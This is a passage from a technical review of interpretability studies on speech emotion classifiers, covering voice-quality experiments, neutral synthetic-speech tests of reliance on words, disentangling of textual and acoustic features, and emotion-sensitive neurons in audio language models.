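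Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a classifier with two branches on four corpora of acted speech. One branch uses wav2vec 2.0, and the other receives cepstral coefficients, energy and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero. They used SHAP to rank the features in the second branch. The top feature for fear was "Feature 1191", one cepstral coefficient at one moment near the middle of the recording, which they associate with a rough sound. However, that moment may fall in a vowel in one recording and a pause in another, so the feature doesn't measure a fixed property of the voice. The ranking also omits the wav2vec 2.0 branch, which is better able to represent words.

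In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) write that an explanation should be both faithful and easy to understand, but that explanations of speech models often have to compromise between the two. Waveform samples are close to the input of a model like wav2vec 2.0, but there are 16,000 per second and people can't easily recognise pitch or speech sounds in them. Spectrograms show time and frequency, though reading them takes training. Cepstral coefficients are compact but even harder to relate to the voice.

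Words and named acoustic features are easier to understand, but the model may not divide the sound into them. Fucci and colleagues recommend scoring the smallest units first, then adding up those scores within each speech sound or word. This would keep detail that word-by-word masking loses, but it would not show how much of a vowel's score comes from which vowel it is and how much from the speaker's tone.

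### Evidence on voice quality

Voice quality has a modest place in feature rankings. Kaloga and Kodrasi's 16 leading properties include the harmonics-to-noise ratio but not jitter or shimmer, although ComParE contains both. Correlation with other features may have hidden the importance of jitter and shimmer, or they may be hard to measure reliably in running speech. Eyben and colleagues cite earlier work in which voice quality and prosody mattered less, and spectral shape more, in noisy or reverberant recordings, probably because noise makes pitch cycles harder to measure.

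None of these rankings shows how much voice quality adds to a classifier that already uses pitch and loudness. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once with all 88 eGeMAPS features and once without the ten that summarise jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, H1–H2 and H1–A3. Eyben and colleagues, Kaloga and Kodrasi, and Dixit and colleagues report no such comparison.

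There is better evidence that voice quality can change a prediction. In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) made synthetic voices speak the same 20 prompts in four ways: ordinary ("modal"), breathy, creaky, and becoming creaky towards the end. They modelled the voices on real speakers, 40 of them from a corpus of American interviews. Software then altered the simulated vibration of the vocal folds while controlling pitch and duration. It also processed the modal versions, so the comparison is not simply between edited and unedited speech.

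Lameris and colleagues ran a public wav2vec 2.0 classifier with eight emotion labels on the 40 speakers' recordings. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each voice quality changed the predictions relative to modal voice, controlling for prompt and speaker. The table lists the effects whose 95% intervals exclude zero.

| Voice | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Breathy | Neutral (+2.24), calm (+1.17) | Surprised (−1.80), fearful (−1.21) |
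| Creaky | None | Fearful (−0.94), happy (−0.52) |
| Creaky at the end | None | Fearful (−0.60) |

The numbers are presumably changes in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of model. If so, a breathy voice multiplied the odds of "neutral" relative to the model's reference emotion by about nine. Since the words stayed the same and pitch did not cause the difference, this classifier must respond to voice quality or to something that changed with it.

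Loudness may also have affected the predictions, because Lameris and colleagues mention controls only for pitch and duration. The speaker's gender had a larger effect than any voice quality, with female voices raising "fearful" by 3.89. The classifier's eight labels match those of RAVDESS, which suggests that it was trained on fixed sentences, where the words would not have helped it tell emotions apart. A classifier trained on IEMOCAP might respond less to breathiness. Lameris and colleagues did not ask people to label the emotions in these recordings, so it is unclear whether the changed predictions were mistakes.

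Audio language models may have less access to voice quality. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, voice-quality features changed with the speaker's pain, but a linear model recovered them poorly from every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Loudness and average pitch were much easier to recover from the early layers. Both models' encoders started from Whisper, so training on transcription may have removed some of the voice-quality information.

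Lameris and colleagues nevertheless found that voice quality changed the hiring recommendations of another audio language model, LFMAudio2-1.5B. It also changed the kind of advice the model gave distressed speakers, as rated by a second language model, but not how far the model's replies acknowledged their emotions. The researchers excluded OpenAI's speech interface from this test because it labelled every speaker as male.

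The evidence on breathiness and creak in emotion classifiers is thus limited, and the only controlled experiment here tested one classifier on synthetic speech. Better tools exist for repeating it. *Synthesizing speech with selected perceptual voice qualities* (2025) describes a system that can vary the strength of creak, even though creak occurs only in parts of an utterance. A researcher could increase creak in small steps at constant loudness and check whether the classifier's predictions change steadily, as they should if it responds to the creak itself.

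## Reading emotional text in a neutral synthetic voice

The experiment with breathy and creaky voices kept the words the same and changed the voice. Other researchers also keep the words, but remove the speaker's emotional tone. They transcribe recordings that people have already rated for emotion, have speech synthesis software read the transcripts in a neutral tone, and run the classifier on the result. Predictions that depended on the speaker's tone should fail, but those that depended on the words can still be correct.

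Suppose a podcast guest says "The landlord kept our deposit" bitterly, and listeners rate the clip as unpleasant, or low in valence. A synthetic voice then says the same sentence in a neutral tone. If the classifier still predicts low valence, that would be weak evidence that it uses the words, because it might predict low valence for every synthetic clip. Researchers therefore convert thousands of clips to synthetic speech and check whether the predictions still rise and fall with the ratings of the originals.

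### From podcasts to synthetic speech

Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023; preprint 2022) first used this test in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* to explain an unusually good result. They fine-tuned seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on MSP-Podcast, the corpus of natural podcast speech, adjusting the weights of the encoder as well as those of the output layer. For arousal and dominance, the best encoder did about as well as an earlier network of a different design. For valence, it reached a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.635, compared with 0.377 for the earlier network.

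Text usually predicts valence better than sound does, so the encoders might have learned to use the words. Wagner and colleagues had software read out the transcripts, which were available for 55% of the test clips. Encoders that predicted valence well from the original clips also did so from the synthetic ones.

Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, examined the best of these encoders more closely. It is a large wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on 63,000 hours of English, including audiobooks and telephone calls. They proceeded as follows:

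1. They trained two classifiers on MSP-Podcast. Both average the vectors from the encoder's last layer and pass the result to an output layer that predicts arousal, valence and dominance. In the fine-tuned version, training also adjusted the encoder's transformer layers, which make up most of the network. In the frozen version, it adjusted only the output layer.
2. A public speech recogniser, wav2vec2-base-960h, transcribed the clips.
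3. The open-source toolkit ESPnet read out the transcripts in a voice modelled on LJ Speech, a corpus of one woman reading aloud.
4. Both classifiers predicted the emotion of the synthetic clips, and the researchers compared the predictions with the human ratings of the originals.

The automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 34.7%, or about one error for every three words spoken. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues accepted it because manual transcripts covered only part of the corpus. The errors probably lowered the scores on synthetic speech, since a classifier can't use a word that the recogniser got wrong.

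### Valence survives and arousal does not

The test set contained 12,902 clips from 60 speakers. The table gives the CCC for each scale as published.

| Classifier | Speech | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuned | Synthetic | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Frozen | Original | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
| Frozen | Synthetic | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

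When a neutral synthetic voice replaced the original speakers, the fine-tuned classifier still predicted valence slightly better than the earlier network had from the real recordings. Its arousal and dominance predictions became nearly useless.

The valence and dominance columns are probably swapped in the two rows for original speech. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took these scores from Wagner and colleagues, who give 0.635 for valence and 0.634 for dominance for the fine-tuned classifier. Correcting the swap would barely change those scores, but the frozen classifier's would become 0.400 for valence and 0.592 for dominance. This would also fit better with Wagner and colleagues' statement that fine-tuning is particularly important for valence, since the printed numbers would mean that it raised valence by only 0.04 and dominance by 0.24.

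The CCC depends on how much the predictions vary as well as on their correlation with the ratings, so the ratio of 0.386 to 0.635 does not mean that words account for 61% of the classifier's performance on valence. Suppose the predictions for synthetic speech correlate perfectly with the ratings and have the same mean, but only a fifth of the standard deviation. The formula given earlier then gives a score of 2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.04 + 1), or about 0.38. Predictions with the same mean and standard deviation as the ratings but a correlation of only 0.38 would get the same score. A synthetic voice that shifted every prediction up or down would lower the score further, even if the classifier used the words exactly as it does in natural speech.

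The arousal score also needs careful interpretation, because a voice that never becomes louder or more agitated will lead to similar arousal predictions for every clip. If the predictions varied a twentieth as much as the ratings, a correlation of 0.4 would give a CCC of only 0.04. The words may therefore be weakly related to the arousal predictions, but they can't have moved the predictions far in the right direction.

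Valence also depends more on words than arousal does in spontaneous Finnish speech. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) combined sound with text and reached a CCC of 0.428 for valence, compared with 0.270 in an earlier study that used only sound from the same corpus. The arousal scores were almost identical, at 0.688 and 0.689. The two studies used different models, so the text may not explain the whole gain in valence, but a generally better model should have improved the arousal score too.

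### What fine-tuning changes

The frozen classifier's valence score on synthetic speech was only 0.015. Its encoder must contain a lot of information about words, because with a little further training it transcribes speech extremely well. However, this classifier does not use that information to predict valence.

If the two columns are swapped, the frozen classifier scored 0.400 on valence for the original clips, presumably from the voice, and fine-tuning added about 0.23. Much of this gain may come from the words, but some could come from better use of the voice, since fine-tuning also raised the arousal score from 0.696 to 0.745, which words can hardly explain.

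This classifier used only the average of the frozen encoder's last layer and a very simple output layer, so its result doesn't show that all classifiers with frozen encoders ignore words. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research in which the middle layers of a large wav2vec 2.0 model contained the most linguistic information, while the last layers went back to encoding acoustic properties. A classifier that takes its vectors from a middle layer, as Combei's did on MELD, might be able to use words without any fine-tuning.

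Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also looked for changes inside the encoder by training probes on each layer to predict 12 linguistic features, such as the number of verbs or negations, and eight acoustic ones, such as mean pitch and jitter. For most features, the probes did about equally well with the frozen and the fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning made clip length much harder to recover, perhaps because length carries little information about emotion in this corpus. It also made the number of words harder to recover from the middle layers. The encoder thus learned to use the words for valence without representing more linguistic information of every kind.

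Wagner and colleagues provide related evidence from natural speech. They combined their fine-tuned encoders with BERT vectors of automatic transcripts and trained a new output network on both. If an encoder already captures the useful information in the words, adding the transcript should help little. The text did not improve valence predictions for the two encoders with the best overall results. The two encoders that gained most were pre-trained on many languages and had been among the weakest on valence without the text. Adding text made arousal and dominance predictions slightly worse.

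The amount of training data also mattered more for valence. With a quarter of the data, the classifier's arousal and dominance scores on MSP-Podcast fell by less than 0.02, but its valence score kept improving as Wagner and colleagues added more data. They suggest that more varied text helps a model connect key words with emotions. This is plausible, although valence could also need more examples because its vocal cues are subtler.

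Wagner and colleagues also warn that fine-tuned encoders may exploit the repeated scripts in IEMOCAP and so get scores that are too optimistic.

### Template sentences and the effect of "not"

Podcast transcripts differ in many ways besides sentiment, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also used sentences that differ by only a word or two. They generated these from the existing air travel tests in CheckList, a toolkit for testing text classifiers. A template such as "That was a(n) … flight" can take a negative word like "dreadful", a neutral one like "commercial" or a positive one like "excellent". They synthesized the sentences with ESPnet in the same neutral voice as before. The table gives the fine-tuned classifier's mean valence predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

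| Test | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.588 |
| Word in a sentence | 0.395 | 0.565 | 0.692 |
| Sentence with a negation | 0.372 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The predictions follow the sentiment of the words, whether the words are alone or in a sentence, but they vary widely. In complete sentences, the predictions differ statistically significantly between negative and neutral words but not between neutral and positive words. The same tests show no large or significant effects on arousal or dominance. The frozen classifier hardly responds to the words on any scale.

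Words that strengthen or weaken a statement did not significantly change the classifier's predictions, although "a really excellent flight" should receive a higher valence than "a somewhat excellent flight". Adding words like "really" to negative sentences should lower their valence, but the mean rose from 0.395 to 0.439, a difference that was also not significant. The classifier appears to respond much more to the sentiment of individual words than to finer shades of meaning.

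Negation lowered the valence predictions for positive, negative and neutral sentences. The drop is correct for positive sentences, since a flight that was not excellent is worse than an excellent one, but negative sentences should have scored higher, since "not dreadful" is better than "dreadful". Predictions for neutral sentences should have stayed about the same, but their mean fell from 0.565 to 0.450, the only significant drop of the three.

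Adding "not" lowered the mean by 0.183 for positive sentences, 0.115 for neutral ones and 0.023 for negative ones, so the gap between positive and negative sentences shrank from 0.297 to 0.137. Subtracting a fixed amount for "not" would have lowered all three means equally, so the classifier may have learned something about how negation weakens the next word, in addition to treating "not" as unpleasant in itself. Alternatively, negative sentences may have had less room to fall because they were already near the lower end of the classifier's usual range.

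The training labels may explain the general drop. In MSP-Podcast, clips with more negations tend to have lower valence ratings (correlation −0.142), while the correlations for arousal (0.033) and dominance (0.018) are close to zero. People presumably say "no", "can't" and "don't" more often when something has gone wrong, and a classifier can reduce its errors slightly by learning this. Probes also recovered the number of negations with up to 70% less error after fine-tuning.

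Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the connection between negation and low valence potentially spurious. It exists in the corpus but accounts for only about 2% of the variation in valence ratings, and it misleads the classifier when someone says "no problem" or "I can't complain". On the original test clips, the classifier also tended to predict too low a valence when there were many negations. The correlation between the number of negations and the size of this error was 0.132. The effect is small, but because these clips are of real voices, it suggests that the classifier gives negation too much weight in natural speech as well.

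### Repeating the test on eleven models

Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) applied the template test to more models in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*. The version revised in 2025 covers the seven encoders from Wagner and colleagues, the newer encoders WavLM and data2vec, an xLSTM network, and CNN14, a convolutional network without pre-training. All were trained for emotion on MSP-Podcast, though the xLSTM encoder stayed frozen.

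The last two columns of the table show how far the mean predicted valence for English sentences with negative or positive words differs from the mean for all the English sentences. The valence scores are averages over several test sets of natural and acted speech.

| Model | Speech in pre-training | Valence, CCC | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 94,000 hours, English | 0.51 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
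| wav2vec 2.0 large robust | 63,000 hours, English | 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| HuBERT large | 60,000 hours, English | 0.49 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| data2vec | 960 hours, English | 0.47 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| HuBERT base | 960 hours, English | 0.40 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 960 hours, English | 0.37 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, VoxPopuli | 100,000 hours, 23 languages | 0.36 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
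| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 hours, English | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R | Over 400,000 hours, 128 languages | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN14 | None | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| xLSTM | 3,000 hours, over 80 languages | 0.14 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The four models that predict valence best are also the four whose predictions change most with the words. data2vec's predictions differ by 0.31 between positive and negative words, or almost two points on the corpus's seven-point rating scale. A buyer who compared only valence scores would therefore choose one of the models that respond most to the words.

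Derington and colleagues suggest that pre-training on several languages makes it harder for a model to learn to use the words. The two multilingual wav2vec 2.0 encoders fit this explanation, but the ordinary large wav2vec 2.0 model does not, because it was pre-trained only on English and still ignored sentiment. data2vec, pre-trained on the same 960 hours of English, responded to sentiment the most. Most of these models were trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

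The effect also appears in emotion categories. Six encoders (the top five in the table and wav2vec 2.0 base) predicted "happy" more often and "sad" less often when the words were positive, and the reverse when they were negative. This matters because many SER systems output categories rather than valence.

For three of the encoders, including the one that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested, positive and negative words also shifted arousal and dominance. The earlier study had found no significant effect on these scales. The later test used up to 2,000 sentences per sentiment and language, so it may have detected a small effect that the earlier one missed, or it may have used a different synthetic voice. A small shift is compatible with the near-zero CCC on podcast transcripts, because most of the variation in arousal ratings would still depend on the original voices.

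Derington and colleagues treat the test as a measure of fairness between languages. A model passes if sentiment affects its predictions about equally in all eight languages, even if the effect is large. A high pass rate is therefore not evidence that a model ignores the words.

### How far synthetic speech resembles the real thing

Classifiers trained on human voices may be unreliable on synthetic ones. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices that expressed emotion clearly enough for human annotators. An emotion2vec classifier trained on human speech correctly classified 71.3% of human IEMOCAP recordings but only 49.6% of the synthetic versions. The synthetic sound itself evidently lowered the classifier's accuracy.

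This objection makes the size of the drop in valence performance, from 0.635 to 0.386, hard to interpret, because unfamiliar sound may account for part of it. It does less to explain why the model could still predict valence to some degree, since random errors caused by an odd voice would not make predictions follow the ratings of the original clips. Ge and colleagues trace most of the mismatch to a step in which recent synthesis systems predict discrete speech tokens, but the ESPnet system in the podcast experiment used an older design without that step.

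Other models may handle synthetic speech better. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) replaced synthetic recordings of users with the original human speech and found very similar results for every audio language model tested, with rank correlations above 0.9. That study examined how models judge replies to a speaker, so its results may not apply to wav2vec 2.0 classifiers.

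A neutral synthetic voice may also carry some emotion. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that ESPnet's voice rises and falls with the structure of the sentence. They did not set it to express emotion, but it learned from a human reader who may have slowed down or lowered her voice at sad passages. If it learned to do the same, a classifier could predict lower valence for sad text without using the words.

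The podcast experiment makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. The frozen classifier could predict valence from human voices, but its valence score on the same synthetic clips was practically zero. Neither classifier could predict arousal, the scale on which vocal cues help most. If the synthetic voice had conveyed much emotion, at least one of these scores should have been higher. However, fine-tuning could have made the classifier sensitive to faint vocal cues that the frozen one missed. As a further check, listeners who do not speak English could rate the synthetic clips. If their ratings were unrelated to those of the original clips, the voice would be an unlikely source of the fine-tuned classifier's valence predictions.

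Even if the synthetic voice were perfectly neutral, the test would not show how much the words count in ordinary speech, because the clips contain no strong vocal cue that could compete with the text. If a real caller said "That was an excellent flight" in an angry voice, the same classifier might rely on the voice instead. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest using emotional voice conversion, which changes the emotion in a voice, to vary the strength of the vocal expression as well as the words. Researchers could then measure how angry the voice must be to cancel the effect of "excellent".

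## Separating textual and acoustic information inside a model

Besides editing recordings or synthesizing speech, researchers can split up the vectors that a speech encoder computes from unaltered recordings. *Disentangling Textual and Acoustic Features of Neural Speech Representations* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks to derive two shorter vectors from each of the encoder's vectors. The textual vector is meant to contain only what a transcript needs, and the acoustic vector is meant to contain whatever else in the recording helps to predict the emotion. Researchers can then measure how well each vector predicts emotion. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper unless dated 2024.

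### The information bottleneck

The method rests on the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data. A network turns the encoder's vector H into a compressed vector Z, which should predict a target Y well while keeping as little as possible of H. The quantity to maximise is

I(Z, Y) − β · I(H, Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards Z for information about the target. The second charges it for everything it retains from H, useful or not, and β sets the price.

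Computing these terms exactly is not feasible for a neural network, so Mohebbi and colleagues use a standard approximation. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

L = −log p(y | z) + β · KL[p(z | h), r(z)]

averaged over the training examples. The first term is large when z leads to a wrong answer. The second needs more explanation. For each number in z, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and then draws the number at random from a normal distribution with those values. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this distribution is from r(z), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is the same for every recording. For a single number, it is

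KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1, the penalty is zero, but the number is noise that carries no information about the recording. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, the number is reliably close to 2 and can carry a signal, but the penalty is ½ · (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8. Training favors this only if the number reduces the first term by more than β times the penalty. When the target is a transcript, information about the speaker's pitch rarely reduces the first term by that much.

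The penalty weight β has to rise gradually, so Mohebbi and colleagues increase it from 0.1 to 1 during training. When they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.3, the compressed vectors predicted their targets well but still overlapped in content. At fixed values of 0.5 or more, training failed and the transcripts were useless.

### Words first, then emotion

Training has two stages, and the encoder stays frozen throughout:

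1. A learned weighted average of the encoder's layers gives one vector for each short frame of sound. A first network compresses it to 128 numbers, the textual vector, from which a linear layer predicts the letters being spoken. The first term of the loss is the usual one for training transcription systems. The 2024 version used 17.4 hours of read speech for this stage.
2. The researchers freeze the first network. A second network of the same design compresses the encoder's vectors again, this time for recordings with emotion labels. An attention layer, which learns how much weight each frame deserves, combines the frames into one vector for the recording. The output layer receives this acoustic vector together with the textual one and predicts the emotion.

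Suppose someone shouts "You ruined it". In the second stage, the output layer already has the words from the textual vector. Encoding "ruined" again in the acoustic vector would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so the model does best by encoding only what the words lack, such as the shouting. If the emotion vector came first, it would encode both "ruined" and the shouting, because both help to predict anger, and nothing in the training would limit it to acoustic information.

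Mohebbi and colleagues also tried training both networks at once. Emotion accuracy fell for all seven encoders in this comparison, for example from 66% to 59% with the large HuBERT model. Transcription mostly got worse too, and failed completely with the base wav2vec 2.0 model.

The order also determines which network encodes the information that words and voice share. If "ruined" is enough to predict anger, the second network does not improve the prediction by encoding the shouting, however clear it is. The acoustic vector therefore contains what the voice adds to the words, which may be much less than a classifier could learn from the voice alone.

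### Checking what each vector contains

To check the separation, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that test what can be read from a vector) on 4,000 recordings of 24 speakers and tested them on 1,000 more. One probe transcribed the speech. The others predicted the speaker, the speaker's gender, and which of four equal-sized groups the recording's average pitch and intensity fell into. The results for the large HuBERT model are typical:

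| Vector | Word error rate | Intensity | Pitch | Gender | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder vector | 0.46 | 47% | 72% | 99% | 92% |
| Textual | 0.32 | 26% | 29% | 55% | 6% |
| Acoustic, trained for emotion | 1.00 | 38% | 51% | 84% | 52% |
| Guessing | 1.00 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4% |

The textual vector works better for transcription than the original vector and reveals almost nothing about pitch, loudness or speaker. The acoustic vector is useless for transcription. Much of this separation comes from the penalty. When Mohebbi and colleagues trained the two networks for the base wav2vec 2.0 model without it, a probe could identify the speaker from the "textual" vector 90% of the time, compared with 7% with the penalty.

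The acoustic vector keeps little information about average pitch and intensity. Across the eight encoders, probes placed recordings in the right quarter for pitch 36% to 51% of the time and for intensity 30% to 39%. A vector trained to identify speakers instead of emotions kept nearly all the pitch information, so the compression itself does not destroy it. Geng and colleagues found that average pitch depends mostly on who is speaking, and average intensity depends on the microphone. A network penalized for each bit it keeps may perform better if it drops both and keeps something like the changes within a sentence, but none of the probes measured those changes.

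The checks do not rule out leakage between the two vectors. The textual vector has one entry per frame, so it also encodes when each letter occurs and could preserve speech rate and pauses, which belong to prosody. The acoustic vector could still contain lexical information, even though a word error rate of 1 shows that a linear probe cannot transcribe the words from it. For example, a vector that encoded only whether the speaker had sworn would also give a word error rate of 1, but it would contain lexical information that predicts anger.

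A further check reduces this second worry. Mohebbi and colleagues applied the trained networks, without retraining, to 384 RAVDESS recordings of two fixed sentences. In a two-dimensional plot, the textual vectors grouped by sentence, while the acoustic vectors formed rough groups by emotion instead. The acoustic vectors must therefore contain at least some information about how people sound that carries over from IEMOCAP to other actors.

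### Emotion accuracy by encoder

For the emotion stage, Mohebbi and colleagues used the common four-class version of IEMOCAP and discarded recordings until the classes were the same size. This left 4,064 utterances, about five hours of speech. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The middle column, from the paper's 2024 version, gives the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on the encoder's original vectors.

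| Encoder | Original vectors (2024) | Textual and acoustic vectors together |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT base | 61.8% | 63% |
| HuBERT large | 57.3% | 66% |
| HuBERT large, trained to transcribe | 54.7% | 65% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 61.4% | 59% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 62.2% | 66% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, trained to transcribe | 63.5% | 60% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, trained to transcribe | 62.1% | 63% |

Compression improved accuracy for five of the seven encoders and lowered it for the two base versions of wav2vec 2.0, so the two short vectors retain most of what this kind of classifier can use. If accuracy had fallen sharply, analyzing the vectors would have revealed little about emotion recognition in general.

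The classifier received both vectors, so the table does not show how much of the accuracy comes from the voice. To find out, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes on each vector separately, one encoder layer at a time.

### Contributions by layer

They repeated both stages on the base models, using the output of a single layer instead of the weighted average. They then froze the resulting vectors and trained one probe to predict emotion from the textual vector and another to predict it from the acoustic one. Both vectors were useful for predicting emotion, but in different layers.

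In wav2vec 2.0 that had not been trained to transcribe speech, the middle layers were best for transcription, and the last layers could not be used for it. In HuBERT, transcription improved steadily towards the last layer. Both encoders predicted emotion best from their middle layers. HuBERT's acoustic vectors contributed most in the middle layers, and its textual vectors contributed most in the last layer.

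Training wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech made the acoustic vectors in its last layers much less useful for classifying emotion. The textual vectors in those layers became more useful, presumably because they now represented the words more accurately. A single score per layer would show only the net decline. Separating the two shows that a classifier built on the last layers of such an encoder has less information about the voice and more about the words.

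An earlier study, Singh and Gupta's *Decoding Emotions* (2023), found the same overall pattern without separating textual and acoustic information. They trained classifiers on every layer of eight encoders, using seven corpora in six languages, and tested them on speakers not used in training. The middle layers generally worked best, and the last layers of encoders trained to transcribe always did worse than those of counterparts without that training. Singh and Gupta attribute this to a loss of prosodic information. Their scores alone could not establish that explanation, but the acoustic vectors support it.

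Their results also suggest that the loss occurs only in the upper layers. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer for two pairs of encoders.

| Encoder | IEMOCAP | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, trained to transcribe | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| HuBERT large | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| HuBERT large, trained to transcribe | 71.4% | 75.3% |

When the emotion classifier can use any layer, transcription training has little effect on its performance. For wav2vec 2.0, the training helped slightly on IEMOCAP, where words predict the emotion, and hurt on RAVDESS, where they cannot. One would expect this pattern if the model lost some information about the voice and gained some about the words. The differences are small, though, and HuBERT lost about one point on both corpora.

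Mohebbi and colleagues chose IEMOCAP because both words and voice influence its labels, but its repeated scripts may also have inflated the contribution of the textual vectors. A corpus of unscripted speech, such as MSP-Podcast, would have been a better test of how the textual and acoustic contributions compare in ordinary use.

### Attention and integrated gradients

The attention layers also show which moments in a recording matter most. Mohebbi and colleagues compared their weights with integrated gradients, a common way of scoring the parts of an input. The score for input i is

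(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

F is the model's output, x is the actual input and x′ is a neutral starting point, often all zeros. The derivative measures how much a small change in input i changes the output. Averaging it along the line from x′ to x avoids relying on its value at a single point, which may be close to zero once the model is confident. For example, if F = x₁ · x₂, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a starting point of zero, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. The score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The score for x₂ is also 3, and the two add up to the output, 6.

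To test whether the scores matched recognisable cues, Mohebbi and colleagues marked the frames of each IEMOCAP test recording that contained a peak or valley in intensity or pitch, or a positive or negative word. They multiplied each frame's score by its mark and summed the results. The scores in a recording add up to 1, so this sum is roughly the share of the total score on marked frames.

| Scores | Intensity peaks and valleys | Pitch peaks and valleys | Positive or negative words |
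|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic attention | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Textual attention | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Acoustic attention favours changes in loudness, and textual attention favours emotional words. Textual attention agrees equally well with intensity and word sentiment. Mohebbi and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis people put on emotional words.

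The lower figures for integrated gradients do not show that the method is worse, because it explained a different classifier, trained on the original wav2vec 2.0 vectors, which may have relied on other moments. The comparison also tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, since it measures agreement with cues that people would expect to matter. The numbers are harder to interpret without a baseline. If a fifth of all frames contained an intensity peak or valley, scores spread evenly over the recording would reach 0.20, the same as integrated gradients. Acoustic attention's 0.41 is still clearly higher than the other two figures in its column.

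### New classifiers on old encoders

Mohebbi and colleagues train new classifiers on frozen encoders. Their results show which information is usable in which layers, but an existing classifier built on the same encoder might use only the words or only the voice.

In Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' podcast experiments, two classifiers started from the same encoder, but only the fine-tuned one used the words to predict valence. One could not have predicted this difference by separating the textual and acoustic information in that encoder. Explaining an existing classifier requires intervening in the computation that produces its answers.

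### Emotion-sensitive neurons

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) study three audio language models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Without retraining the models, they look for neurons that are more active for one emotion than for the others, switch these neurons off or amplify them, and measure how the answers change.

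A neuron here is a single gate value in the language model's feed-forward blocks, which process the vector at each position in the input. The gate controls how much of one intermediate result passes on. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model hears recordings from IEMOCAP, MELD or MSP-Podcast and chooses one of five emotions by number. The order of the options changes at random, so a preference for "3" does not favour any emotion.
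2. For recordings that the model labels correctly, the researchers count how often each neuron's gate value is above zero. Dividing by the number of positions gives the neuron's activation rate for each emotion.
3. A selection rule ranks the neurons for each emotion, and the top 0.5% become its emotion-sensitive neurons.
4. On new recordings, the researchers set the gate values of these neurons to zero, or multiply them by a factor above 1, and compare the accuracy with that of the unaltered model.

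The rule for selecting neurons matters a great deal. Suppose a neuron is active at 30% of positions in angry speech, 22% in sad speech, and 15%, 15% and 13% for the other three emotions. One rule ranks neurons by their rate for anger, which is 30% here. A second assigns each neuron to the emotion with the highest rate and takes the difference between its highest and second-highest rates, here 8 percentage points. A third subtracts the neuron's average rate across the five emotions, 19%, from its rate for anger, which gives 11 percentage points.

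The first rule tends to find neurons that are active all the time. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons it selected in Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy fell by about 35 points for the chosen emotion and for all the others, so these neurons are important but not specific to one emotion. The other two rules worked much better. The table shows the results for the second rule as changes in percentage points, averaged over the three corpora.

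| Model | Switched off: same emotion | Switched off: other emotions | Random neurons switched off | Amplified: same emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

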